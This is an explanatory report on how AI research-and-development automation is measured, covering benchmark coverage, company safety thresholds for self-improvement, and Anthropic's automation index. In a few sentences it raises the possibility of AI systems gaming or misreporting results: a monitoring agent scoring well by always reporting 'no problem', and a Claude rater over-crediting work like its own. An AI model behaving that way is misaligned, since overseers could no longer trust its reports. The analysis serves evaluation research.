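A task is well-specified if its goal and test of success are fixed in advance, as in "Remove the third change and report the loss." "Find out why the new method works" is open-ended, since the researcher has to decide what would count as an explanation. METR's older tasks are well-specified by design, so that people and AI agents get the same fair instructions and software can grade the result. Lee points out that in a workplace, what needs doing is sometimes unclear, the goal may change during the project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

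In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its milestone of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction and can handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition covers task length, how clearly the task is specified, and dependence on people, but it sets no success rate and no limit on how much help the system may receive. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

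The later figures suggest that the missing success rate is important. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. A system can apparently qualify as a research intern while failing at most tasks in both ranges. OpenAI warns in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) that some of the improvement may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate.

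These rates are surprisingly low compared with METR's estimate eight months earlier that Opus 4.6 would succeed half the time at 12-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam blames automated pass/fail tests, which favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in real jobs. That probably explains part of the gap, but METR times outsiders doing the tasks, whereas OpenAI estimates how long a person would need, so "four hours" may not mean the same thing in both. OpenAI's researchers also choose what to delegate, and they may hand over harder work as the agents improve.

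METR's November tests are more direct evidence about open-ended work. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results on well-specified tasks therefore need to be labeled as such wherever they appear. This applies to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as before, which relies on scores from well-specified tests (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

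### How cheaply somebody can check the result

Evaluators should record how clear a task's goal is separately from how easy its results are to check, because a task can have either property without the other. "Reduce the loss of our largest model by 1%" is a clear goal, but testing an idea for it could require a full training run. A colleague can quickly see whether a chart has become easier to read, even if nobody could have defined "easier to read" beforehand.

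Quick and easy checks help AI in two ways. Developers can use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. An agent can also use them while it works, to test and correct its attempts. Both are difficult when a result takes months to confirm, as it may when the task is choosing a research direction.

An automatic check can also miss much of what people want from the work. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, which had taken people 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that the projects could have used as they were. Of those 15, the four that passed the human-written tests all lacked adequate tests of their own,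 and three of the four had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four.

The sample was tiny, the projects had unusually strict standards, and the model is now old. But a larger METR study, reported in March 2026, had a similar result. It covered 296 code changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four people who maintain the software reviewed the changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. That figure is adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers, who accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted.

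METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises. A task list should record who or what judges success. In the ablation study, software can confirm that the code runs and produces a loss figure, but a careful reader has to confirm that the code removed only the intended change.

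### Computing power and dependence on other people

The computing power a task needs can change the kind of ability it demands. Suppose a team is testing five changes to a model. Removing each change in turn takes five runs, plus one for comparison, while trying every combination takes 2⁵ = 32. If each run takes one chip-hour on a small model, the team can do all 32 and doesn't need to choose well. If each takes 100,000 chip-hours, all 32 would take 3.2 million, and picking the few runs worth doing requires real judgement. "Choose the ablations" could therefore be the easiest or the hardest task on a list. An evaluator should record both the computing power for one attempt and the number of attempts the compute budget allows.

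One of the five tasks METR used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 was "Budget NanoGPT Speedrun", a constrained version of the public NanoGPT speedrun competition. An agent that does well when it can make thousands of attempts may do badly when it is limited to twenty.

Dependence on other people matters when a task requires information, permission or agreement that isn't in the files. The engineer in the ablation study may have to ask for time on the cluster, or may have heard at lunch that the fourth change has a bug. METR's tests leave out this kind of dependence. Even the open-source projects in its 2025 study were unusually convenient in this respect, because their developers communicated entirely in public and the agent had the context it needed.

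A company can reduce this dependence by writing down decisions and giving agents access to the records. The property therefore describes the workplace as much as the task, so an agent may succeed at a task in one company and fail at the same task in another.

### Why two tasks in the same class can differ

The table below applies the five properties to the ablation study. The entries are illustrative and assume large, expensive runs.

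| Part | Human time | Goal | Checking the result | Computing power | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the ablations | An hour | Open-ended | Slow and uncertain | None at first | Project lead |
| Write the code | A day | Clear | Mostly automatic | Little | Few |
| Launch the runs | An hour | Clear | Quick for crashes, slow for wrong settings | A great deal | Cluster team |
| Watch the runs | Minutes, many times | Fairly clear | Usually quick | Almost none | Engineer on call |
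| Interpret the results | A day | Open-ended | May need more runs | Sometimes a great deal | Colleagues |

Launching a run and watching it both belong to Epoch AI's Run category, but they have little else in common. By METR's definition, watching a run for three weeks is mostly a short task repeated many times rather than one very long task, and the agent has the logs it needs for each check. Launching a run requires the right data, settings and permissions all at once. Some of the necessary information may be known only to colleagues, and a single wrong setting can spoil an expensive run.

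These differences may explain why OpenAI's agents did so much better at monitoring, but the success rates alone can't confirm it. Most training runs are healthy most of the time, so an agent could also score well by always reporting "no problem". OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by recording the properties of each job. It would need the monitoring success rate for sessions in which something went wrong, and the launch success rate for runs whose settings were all written down in advance.

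## How task classes are used to choose and interpret evaluations

Evaluators can use a task list to choose tests and interpret scores before rating any tasks. They list the classes of work, assign each benchmark task to the classes it requires, and look for classes without any tasks. Then they limit their claims from a score to the work the benchmark tests.

### From a list of classes to a limited claim

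Epoch AI's six functions (Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate) can serve as the list of classes. Assigning tasks to them is difficult because most benchmark tasks involve several kinds of work. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of research automation, assigns each benchmark to a single research stage. Its "coding" stage includes a set of 201 open-ended machine-learning research tasks, a biology research benchmark, and PostTrainBench, which covers post-training. Single labels make benchmarks easy to look up, but a reader who used them to find gaps in coverage would wrongly conclude that none of these three benchmarks involves analysing results.

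Only the activities that the scored result requires should count, as Hua and colleagues recommend. A practical test is whether the score would fall if the agent did the activity badly.

The gaps an evaluator finds depend on how finely they divide the classes. The Run class may look covered because one benchmark requires a short training job to finish, even though no benchmark involves a failing cluster. Evaluators should therefore check for gaps using the finest divisions to which they can reliably assign tasks.

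For the last step, Hua and colleagues want every benchmark report to state which activity the tasks represent, in what setting the system works, and what product the graders score. Their example is SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model fixes real problems in open-source software. A higher score means the agent can write a patch that passes the benchmark's tests, given a description of the problem and a copy of the code. It doesn't show that the agent can clarify what users want, review a colleague's code or plan a release. The materials supplied also affect what a score shows. If a research benchmark gives the agent the relevant papers, for instance, the score is little evidence of whether the agent could have found them.

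Some benchmark builders start with task classes. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) introduces AARRI-Bench, whose builders sorted tasks by research scenario and by the scope of the agent's work, to cover everything a research agent needs to do. But they also chose tasks that are straightforward for human researchers and hard for agents. A suite like this can have a task in every class and still make agents look worse than they would on a typical day's work, because the tasks chosen may not be representative.

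### How the main public suites sort their tasks

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, has seven environments, which METR groups by what the agent has to improve. In two, the agent speeds up code, either a fine-tuning script or a kernel (a small program that runs directly on the chip). In three, it lowers a model's loss by repairing a model with scrambled input weights, using small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one, or building a language model without common operations such as division. In the last two, it raises a success rate by fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions or writing software that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems.

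For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. METR scaled the scores so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. But the experts gained more from extra time. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

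The two-hour result supports the claim that agents improved a given number faster than experts did when both had working code, a fixed goal and two hours. Summarizing it as "AI beats experts at AI research" would be careless. METR's three groups don't help evaluators describe the result more precisely, because they classify tasks by the number to improve and not by the work required. For example, speeding up a kernel and speeding up a fine-tuning script are in the same group, but the first requires knowledge of the chip and the second mostly requires finding wasted steps.

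OpenAI's MLE-bench, also from 2024, consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. OpenAI sorted them by problem type, such as image classification, and by complexity. A competition has low complexity if an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time, and high complexity if that would take more than ten hours. Twenty-two competitions are low complexity, 38 are medium and 15 are high. The score is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal against the human entrants. The best agent in 2024 scored 16.9%, and by January 2026 a system called ML-Master 2.0 had reached 56.4%.

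Sorting tasks by problem type is useful to a data scientist but less useful to someone studying frontier AI. The subjects of the competitions used in *PrimeScientist* (2026) include medical imaging, materials, plant health and authorship. Owen chose other tasks for his interviews because Kaggle competitions are further from what AI researchers do.

PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, requires an agent to reproduce the main results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide each reproduction into a tree of ever smaller requirements. Together the trees have 8,316 leaves, the smallest requirements, which a grader can mark individually. For each leaf, the grader checks one of three things: whether the agent wrote a correct implementation (code), whether the code ran (execution), or whether the outcome matches the paper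 (result).

Each branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of one part and *w*ᵢ is its weight. Suppose a branch has a code leaf with weight 2, an execution leaf with weight 1 and a result leaf with weight 1. An agent that writes perfect code but never runs it scores 2/4, or 50%.

PaperBench is unusually easy to interpret because the kinds of leaf in its rubrics partly separate Build from Run. OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full benchmark with one harness but 43.4% on a version that marks only the code. The best agent in the main comparison scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. Like the 2024 scores on the other suites, these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

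CORE-Bench, built by researchers at Princeton University in 2024, covers the easier job of rerunning a paper's published code. It has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the agent receives the program's output and only has to read results from it. At the middle level, it receives instructions for setting up the software. At the hardest, it has to install everything and work out which commands to run. Because the levels differ in the kind of work as well as in difficulty, an evaluator would have to classify each one separately.

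In 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the benchmark's hardest tasks. In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of its creators, declared the benchmark solved after Opus 4.5 reached 95% in Claude Code. Automatic grading had given it only 78%, and correcting grading errors by hand raised the score to 95%. Evaluators should check some of the failures themselves before treating a low score as evidence that AI can't do a class of work.

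Kirgis and colleagues sort earlier AI R&D experiments by what the agent does and by who or what judges the result. Their categories differ most from the suites' own labels by including a group for tasks that software can verify, such as those in RE-Bench. Whether software can verify a task is a useful second label for any coverage check, because a class can have many benchmarks that all test only its easily verified part.

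### The companies' own tests and thresholds

When AI companies release a major model, they publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. They use their tests of AI R&D ability to judge whether the model has reached a threshold at which stronger precautions apply. The tests and thresholds change between releases, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken similar approaches.

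OpenAI's policy of April 2025 has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI R&D, which OpenAI would also infer if a generation of progress took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 used MLE-bench, PaperBench, code changes that OpenAI staff had made, and 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. For each of these problems, the model gets the project's code and records and has to explain what went wrong.

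A 2026 survey question closely resembles the wording of the "High" threshold, more so than any benchmark score. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. But this preference doesn't show which work the model does well, and a researcher might choose the model simply because it is available at night and can run ten jobs at once.

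The policy Anthropic applied in 2025 included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested tasks such as speeding up kernels, training a small language model faster, forecasting a time series and writing a compiler, and set a pass mark for each. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of these marks, so Anthropic could no longer use the tests to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It relied instead on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

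The pass marks were useful only while models failed to reach them. A model that can't speed up a kernel probably can't replace a junior researcher, but a model may be able to speed up a kernel and still be unable to do the rest of the job.

Google DeepMind has one level for models that substantially accelerate AI development and another for models that could automate the work of one of its research teams at a similar cost. It uses RE-Bench for both. For Gemini 2.5, it left out two of the seven environments because they need internet access, which it didn't allow for security reasons. Those were the only two in which the agent raises a success rate, so the evaluation included no tasks from one of METR's three groups. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on METR's scale, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, it cut the running time of a fine-tuning script from 300 seconds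 to 47, while the reference solution took 94. DeepMind still considered the average too low to trigger an alert.

These tests leave out choosing research directions, looking after a run for weeks, keeping a cluster healthy and agreeing on a plan with colleagues. The thresholds concern a whole job, a whole team or a company's overall pace, so people have to infer a lot from the scores. Staff surveys partly fill the gap, but outsiders can't easily check them. Toner and colleagues found that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that early transparency laws don't focus on this subject.

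Epoch AI hopes companies will adopt a common vocabulary in their model cards. If all three companies reported their tests by function, a reader could see at once that each had tested Build and none had tested Decide. This would take little extra work, since the companies could label the tests they already run.

### Where the tests cluster

The table below shows how far each suite tests Epoch AI's six functions. "Yes" means graders score the work fairly directly. "Partly" means the agent has to do some of the work, but graders score only its effect on another result. "No" means the task supplies the result of the work or doesn't require it. The CORE-Bench column refers to the hardest level, and the last column covers OpenAI's staff code changes and its 20 problems from delayed projects. Anthropic's 2025 tasks would have much the same entries as RE-Bench.

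| Function | RE-Bench | MLE-bench | PaperBench | CORE-Bench | OpenAI's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | No: goal fixed | No: goal fixed | No: paper supplies the idea | No: paper supplies the idea | No: problem fixed |
| Design | Partly: agent picks what to try | Partly: agent picks a modelling approach | Partly: agent fills in missing details | No: experiment exists | Partly: agent picks what to check |
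| Build | Yes: code must perform well | Yes: code must predict well | Yes: code leaves | Partly: agent only sets up software | Yes: code changes |
| Run | Partly: short jobs | Partly: training must finish in a day | Yes: execution leaves | Yes: code must run | No: runs are over |
| Analyze | Partly: results guide the next attempt | Partly: results guide the next attempt | Partly: results must match, without an explanation | Partly: agent reads off values | Yes: agent explains the delay |
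| Communicate | No: only the score counts | No: only predictions count | No: write-up earns little | No: short answers | No: only correctness counts |

Four of the seven clear entries are in the Build row, and Decide and Communicate have no tests. The suites cover three of the six functions if only "Yes" counts, and four if "Partly" also counts. Some cells are debatable. For example, the RE-Bench environment about predicting the best settings for a large run is mostly analysis, so a rater could reasonably enter "Yes".

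Coverage looks worse one level down in the classification. Within Run, PaperBench and CORE-Bench require code to run to completion, which at most resembles a small part of monitoring. No suite in the table tests hardware operations or the reliability of a public service.

AI may perform well in a class that has no tests. Monitoring has no proper test in the table, for example, yet agents at OpenAI complete most of the monitoring jobs that researchers give them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI also sorted its agents' activity into Epoch AI's six phases and found that high-level planning remained rare. Both kinds of work are poorly tested, so benchmark scores alone would not have shown that agents already do much of the monitoring while people still do most of the high-level planning.

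Newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps. In FIRE-Bench, which *PrimeScientist* uses, an agent designs and runs experiments to answer a question about AI, such as which examples neural networks learn first. The score measures how well the agent's conclusions agree with the published findings, so FIRE-Bench covers Design and Analyze more directly than RE-Bench does. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists others, including InferenceBench for the systems that run trained models and AutoResearchBench for finding scientific literature. AutoResearchBench tests the study of other work, which is one of Owen's areas but has no category of its own in Epoch AI's list.

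*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* also identifies a gap that the table doesn't show. Most of these benchmarks measure progress on one problem at a time, so they can't show whether an agent uses what it learned on one project to do the next one better. Human researchers, for example, usually choose projects more carefully after several have failed. Testing for this kind of learning requires a sequence of related tasks, even if the individual tasks already cover the six functions well.

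Tests of research taste come closest to measuring Decide, though most models score close to chance on them. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues cover everything from design to a written paper, but the agent starts with a question that has already been chosen, so even these evaluations leave out most of Decide. They are also too slow and expensive to repeat for every release.

### The tests researchers asked for

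Owen's interviews show how researchers would fill the gaps. He first described two proposed tests. In one, an agent replaces a model's attention mechanism (the part that relates words to one another) with a version that needs less computation, then trains and evaluates the result. In the other, the agent finds a fault in code that runs several operations on a chip at once.

Five of the eight participants thought that an agent that could do the first kind of work would speed up AI R&D significantly, and six thought the same about the second kind. One participant had spent at least a month on different versions of attention and estimated that such an agent would automate 60% of his time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

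The participants who were pessimistic about automation also thought that success on these tests would change little. They could agree with the optimists about how quickly AI would improve and still disagree about how much of AI R&D the tests represented. Mapping the tests to tasks, and recording how many hours each task takes, might narrow that disagreement.

Participants then suggested tests that did not yet exist. Some wanted evaluators to start with work that takes many hours and looks easy to automate. Two wanted tests of the hardest work, in case that work slowed everything else down. The table pairs the main suggestions with the closest tests found in this comparison or earlier ones.

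| Suggested test | Function | Closest later test |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a key measure in a large project, with a free choice of method | Decide and Design | NanoGPT speedrun, on a very small model |
| Suggest what to do after a surprising result or an obstacle | Design | Anthropic's next-step test |
| Improve a dataset until a model trained on it does better | Build | PostTrainBench, where the agent finds its own data |
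| Notice that a training run is going wrong and suggest a fix | Run | None |
| Reproduce an error that appears only sometimes | Build | OpenAI's problems from delayed projects, in part |
| Use existing data to work out how performance changes with scale | Analyze | RE-Bench's environment on predicting settings |
| Handle communication and priorities in a team | Communicate and Decide | None |

Monitoring is the most surprising omission, since a company could build a test from its own logs. It could cut off the logs of past runs at various points and ask an agent whether anything is wrong. The test would need many examples of both healthy and faulty runs. Outside researchers would struggle to build a realistic version, because few of them have logs from runs on thousands of chips.

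Four participants wanted tests to include many variations of each task, because an agent might do well on a single example that resembles its training data. Two wanted evaluators to report average as well as best performance, since an agent that succeeds once in five attempts still needs somebody to check all five. Another suggested dividing the attention task into about 15 steps, so that evaluators could see progress before an agent could finish the whole task. Real bugs from public forums would make debugging tests more realistic, but their solutions may already be in the training data.

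When Owen asked participants how they would design evaluations, five proposed measuring how much more productive researchers become with AI. Owen recommends using both productivity studies, which are better for following gradual change, and tests of autonomous agents, which could give warning of a sudden jump in automation.

### Sampling from a list

The participants' suggestions still reflect what seemed relevant to eight people. The alternative is to start from a complete list of tasks and sample from it. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, did this for the wider economy.

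Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks were digital, weighted by O*NET's ratings for relevance, importance and frequency. The resulting 44 occupations include software developers but not AI researchers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned pieces of their own work into tasks, which Patwardhan and colleagues matched to O*NET's task statements to check coverage. The full set has 1,320 tasks, with at least 30 for each occupation, and a task takes an expert seven hours on average.

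Other professionals compared the AI's work with an expert's on a subset of 220 tasks, without being told which was which. In the 2025 results, they judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be as good as or better than the expert's.

Starting from a list of occupations makes it obvious when one has no tasks in the evaluation. Someone who picks tasks because they seem relevant will tend to pick familiar ones, and won't notice an occupation that never came to mind. However, a list doesn't prevent selection within an occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need proprietary software, a great deal of unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. They also gave the AI the full context at the start, and found that models did worse with some of it removed.

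GDPval's exclusions would remove much of the work of AI R&D, because frontier companies work in private codebases, leave important details unwritten, and settle many questions in conversation. A top-down benchmark built under GDPval's rules could therefore include examples of all of Epoch AI's sixty-odd tasks and still miss the hardest part of each.

The cost would also be high. Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each sample, for a total of 220 × 9 = 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The same method applied to five examples of each of sixty AI R&D tasks would need 300 × 9 = 2,700 comparisons per model, made by people whose time is among the most expensive in the industry. Their automatic grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other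 71% of the time, but a grader trained to judge spreadsheets and reports may be less accurate at judging experiments.

A cheaper version would use the list mainly to decide which classes need new tests. An evaluator could keep the existing benchmarks for Build, ask a company for a few recent examples in each class that has no tests, and pay for human grading only in classes where software can't grade the result.

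### Is one hard class enough?

If AI R&D requires every class of task, then performance on the class AI does worst might be enough to determine whether AI can do AI R&D on its own. For example, an agent that can't choose sensible research directions can't run a research programme alone, however well it codes. An evaluator could save a lot of money by testing only the weakest class.

This reasoning is sound for ruling out full automation, because it is enough to show that AI reliably fails at something the research requires. Success in the hard class doesn't establish full automation, since AI might still fail at other tasks. The reasoning also doesn't work for thresholds about acceleration, such as Google DeepMind's first level and OpenAI's "High" threshold. These concern how much AI helps people, and AI could help enormously with Build and Run while people still make every decision.

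Evaluators also need to know which class of task is hardest, and this may change between models. For example, according to *Infobae*'s account of OpenAI's November report, pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named, so an evaluator who had tested idea generation only in post-training would have seen no change.

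Agents may also avoid the work they do badly, for example by trying thousands of ideas instead of judging which are promising, if each run takes as little compute as in the speedrun. A low score on a test of judgement therefore doesn't show whether judgement is a bottleneck.

The class that seems most likely to be a bottleneck has the weakest tests. A test on which most models score close to chance could miss a real improvement, and a company that relied on it alone would be reassured by a run of poor scores. Inexpensive tests in the other classes are a sensible precaution, especially for monitoring and launching runs, where a company can check an agent's answer against what happened.

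## Rating how far real work is automated

A model could pass a test in every class of AI R&D and still do little of the work at the company that built it. If an agent launches training runs flawlessly in an evaluation, but the company's security rules don't let agents start anything on the main cluster, engineers still launch every run. Conversely, OpenAI's researchers already hand monitoring to agents, although no major public suite tests monitoring properly. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

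### What a company could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, gives two reasons why benchmark scores may not reflect automation in practice. Benchmarks leave out the friction of fitting a tool into real work, and most of them cover software engineering rather than generating and prioritising ideas. The paper therefore proposes over a dozen metrics. Some measure AI progress and human oversight, while the rest measure the extent of automation and fall into three groups.

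| Kind of evidence | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Ability in tests | AI R&D evaluations; randomised trials that compare people and AI |
| Automation in practice | Staff surveys; use of AI in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time |
| Organisational indicators | Number of researchers; distribution of computing power; capital's share of R&D spending; lists of what AI systems have permission to do |

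Companies can easily collect most of the organisational indicators, and outsiders can estimate some of them from public sources. But these indicators measure the automation of tasks only indirectly. If a company spends more on chips and less on salaries, AI may have replaced some researchers, or chips may have become more expensive. Records of how researchers spend their time are more informative but harder to collect, because someone has to install time-tracking software and persuade people to use it.

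Chan and colleagues don't expect any one metric to track automation perfectly, and recommend reading the metrics together. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, the combination would be more worrying than either change alone. These metrics don't rate individual tasks, but Epoch AI's scale does.

### Epoch AI's scale, level by level

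Epoch AI's ratings of 0 to 5 are also called AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The table pairs each level with a task at an imaginary AI company. The examples and their ratings are illustrative and do not come from Epoch AI.

| Level | Epoch AI's definition, shortened | Example | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | Agree with another team on who gets the cluster next week | Two managers settle it in conversation |
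| AL1, marginal | Occasionally convenient, but the work and who does it stay the same | Choose next quarter's research direction | The team leader asks a model for ideas, then decides as she always has |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | Interpret an ablation study | AI draws the charts and points out two odd runs; the researcher checks them and works out the explanation |
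| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | Write code for a new experiment | AI writes most of the files, but the researcher specifies each one and connects them |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | Make a data-loading script twice as fast | The agent finds the slow steps, rewrites them and tests the result; the engineer redirects it once and approves |
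| AL5, autonomous | Works end to end with little or no human involvement | Repair and rerun evaluation jobs that crash overnight | The agent notices the crash, fixes the cause and files the results; nobody has to approve anything |

The lower levels depend mainly on how much AI helps, and the upper levels on who controls the work, so a higher level does not always mean that AI was more useful. If AI finds the one faulty line in a huge codebase and saves an engineer a week, but she drives the search and reviews every suggestion, the task is AL2. If another engineer hands an agent a chore that would have taken her ten minutes, the task is AL4, even though AI saved far less time.

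The levels also don't measure the quality of the work. An agent that produces a complete but worthless analysis from a short request has, in one sense, completed the task. Raters need a rule for such cases, and a sensible one is to rate only work that somebody later used.

Denain, Kwon and Ho, who compiled the list, made the first ratings in June 2026. They call the ratings quite subjective and suggest that companies could improve on them with internal benchmarks. Each task has one number for "current AIs", so the ratings can't show differences between companies, such as whether they let agents restart training runs. The ratings are best read as three informed people's estimates of typical practice. A company can use the same scale to rate what happened on its own projects, as Anthropic has done.

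### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measurements: how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first, a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, uses Epoch AI's scale.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the ratings draw on internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's researchers sampled 20% of activities each week and that a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. The results for August follow.

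| Level | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D work, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AL5 | None |
| AL4 | 26% (under 1% in February) |
| AL3 | At least 64%, by subtraction |
| AL0 to AL2 | Under 10%, by subtraction |

Anthropic gives a combined figure for the middle of this table, with over 90% of work at AL3 or above, which is easy to misread. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90%, which would total more than 100%. TecnoAndroid describes the 26% as work the models do autonomously, although at AL4 a person supervises and approves the output.

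With 15,000 tasks, random sampling error is small. If the tasks were independent, the standard error on a share of 26% would be √(0.26 × 0.74 / 15,000), or about 0.4 percentage points. Whether the researchers sampled employees or activities matters more. A sample of employees could miss a small team whose work is unusual, such as the people who keep the cluster running, while a sample of activities would overrepresent people who leave many short records. The result also depends on how the researchers weighted the tasks, such as whether a ten-minute fix counts as much as a month-long investigation.

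The finding that no work is at AL5 depends partly on how one reads the definition. Epoch AI requires little or no human involvement from start to finish. In Mint's account of the index, a system at AL5 would identify a problem, determine what work it required, and develop, test and deploy a solution. If an agent converts result files to a new format every night and nobody looks at them, that is plausibly AL5 on Epoch AI's wording but not on Mint's, because the agent had no problem to identify. Task size also matters, because longer tasks have more points at which a person might step in. There could therefore be many small steps that no person touches even if no work is rated AL5.

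### Has AI taken over old work or added new work?

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. This can distort the index in either direction. For example, people may move to new tasks that AI can't do, which lowers the share of AI-led work even as AI takes over everything they did before. Anthropic compared recent work with a basket of tasks from January 2026 and, according to TecnoAndroid, found no increase in entirely new tasks done by people.

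That is reassuring about new human work, but AI can also take on tasks that nobody used to do. A company might have 100 tasks in February, of which AI leads one. By August, people still do the other 99, but agents have begun 34 extra tasks that the company would never have paid a person to do. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, but has taken over none that people used to do. This extreme case can't explain why AI now contributes at least at AL3 to almost everything. But Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, so extra tasks could be numerous.

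A fixed basket of tasks would separate the two effects. Raters would take the January tasks, find out who does each of them now, and leave out any that have appeared since. Economists measure inflation in a similar way, by pricing the same goods every month. The drawback in both cases is that the basket slowly goes out of date.

### Claude rates Claude

Anthropic had its own model make the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. People could hardly have read the messages from 15,000 tasks by hand, but a Claude model might give too much credit to work that resembles its own. The company also has a stake in the result. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, which might make a high figure attractive, though a company close to one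 of its own safety thresholds might prefer a low one.

The records may introduce more error than the rater. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems' extensive logs make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work. A researcher who thinks about a problem on the way home and changes the plan the next morning may leave one line on Slack, while the agent that carries out the new plan leaves hundreds of pages of logs. A rater, human or AI, who works only from the records will tend to miss the researcher's thinking and overstate the agent's part.

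The February figure counts against a simple version of the bias objection. A rater that gave Claude too much credit for leading work would probably have put February's share above 1% too. Bias could explain the rise only if the rater or the records changed between the two months, for example if Anthropic switched to a newer rating model or staff began keeping agents' logs where the sample would include them. Anthropic could rule this out by having one model rerate both months from the same kind of records.

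TecnoAndroid also reports a human check, but on the measurement of computing power. Reviewers looked at 14% of about 10,000 computing sessions, and their results differed from the automatic ones by one to two percentage points. Deciding whether a session belonged to safety research is much easier than deciding who led a project. Matching totals can also hide errors if the automatic method wrongly counts some sessions as safety work and misses as many others.

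### Where collaborating ends and leading begins

The headline figure depends on the line between AL3 and AL4, which the definitions leave vague. At AL3, AI does "large chunks" under "close" direction, and at AL4 it does "most of the task" from a "high-level" request. If a more lenient rater moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4, Anthropic's figure would rise from 26% to about 32%.

Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people rates each session by the user's share of planning decisions and the user's share of execution decisions. A model reads each session and lists the meaningful decisions. It sorts them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), then attributes each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made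 about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

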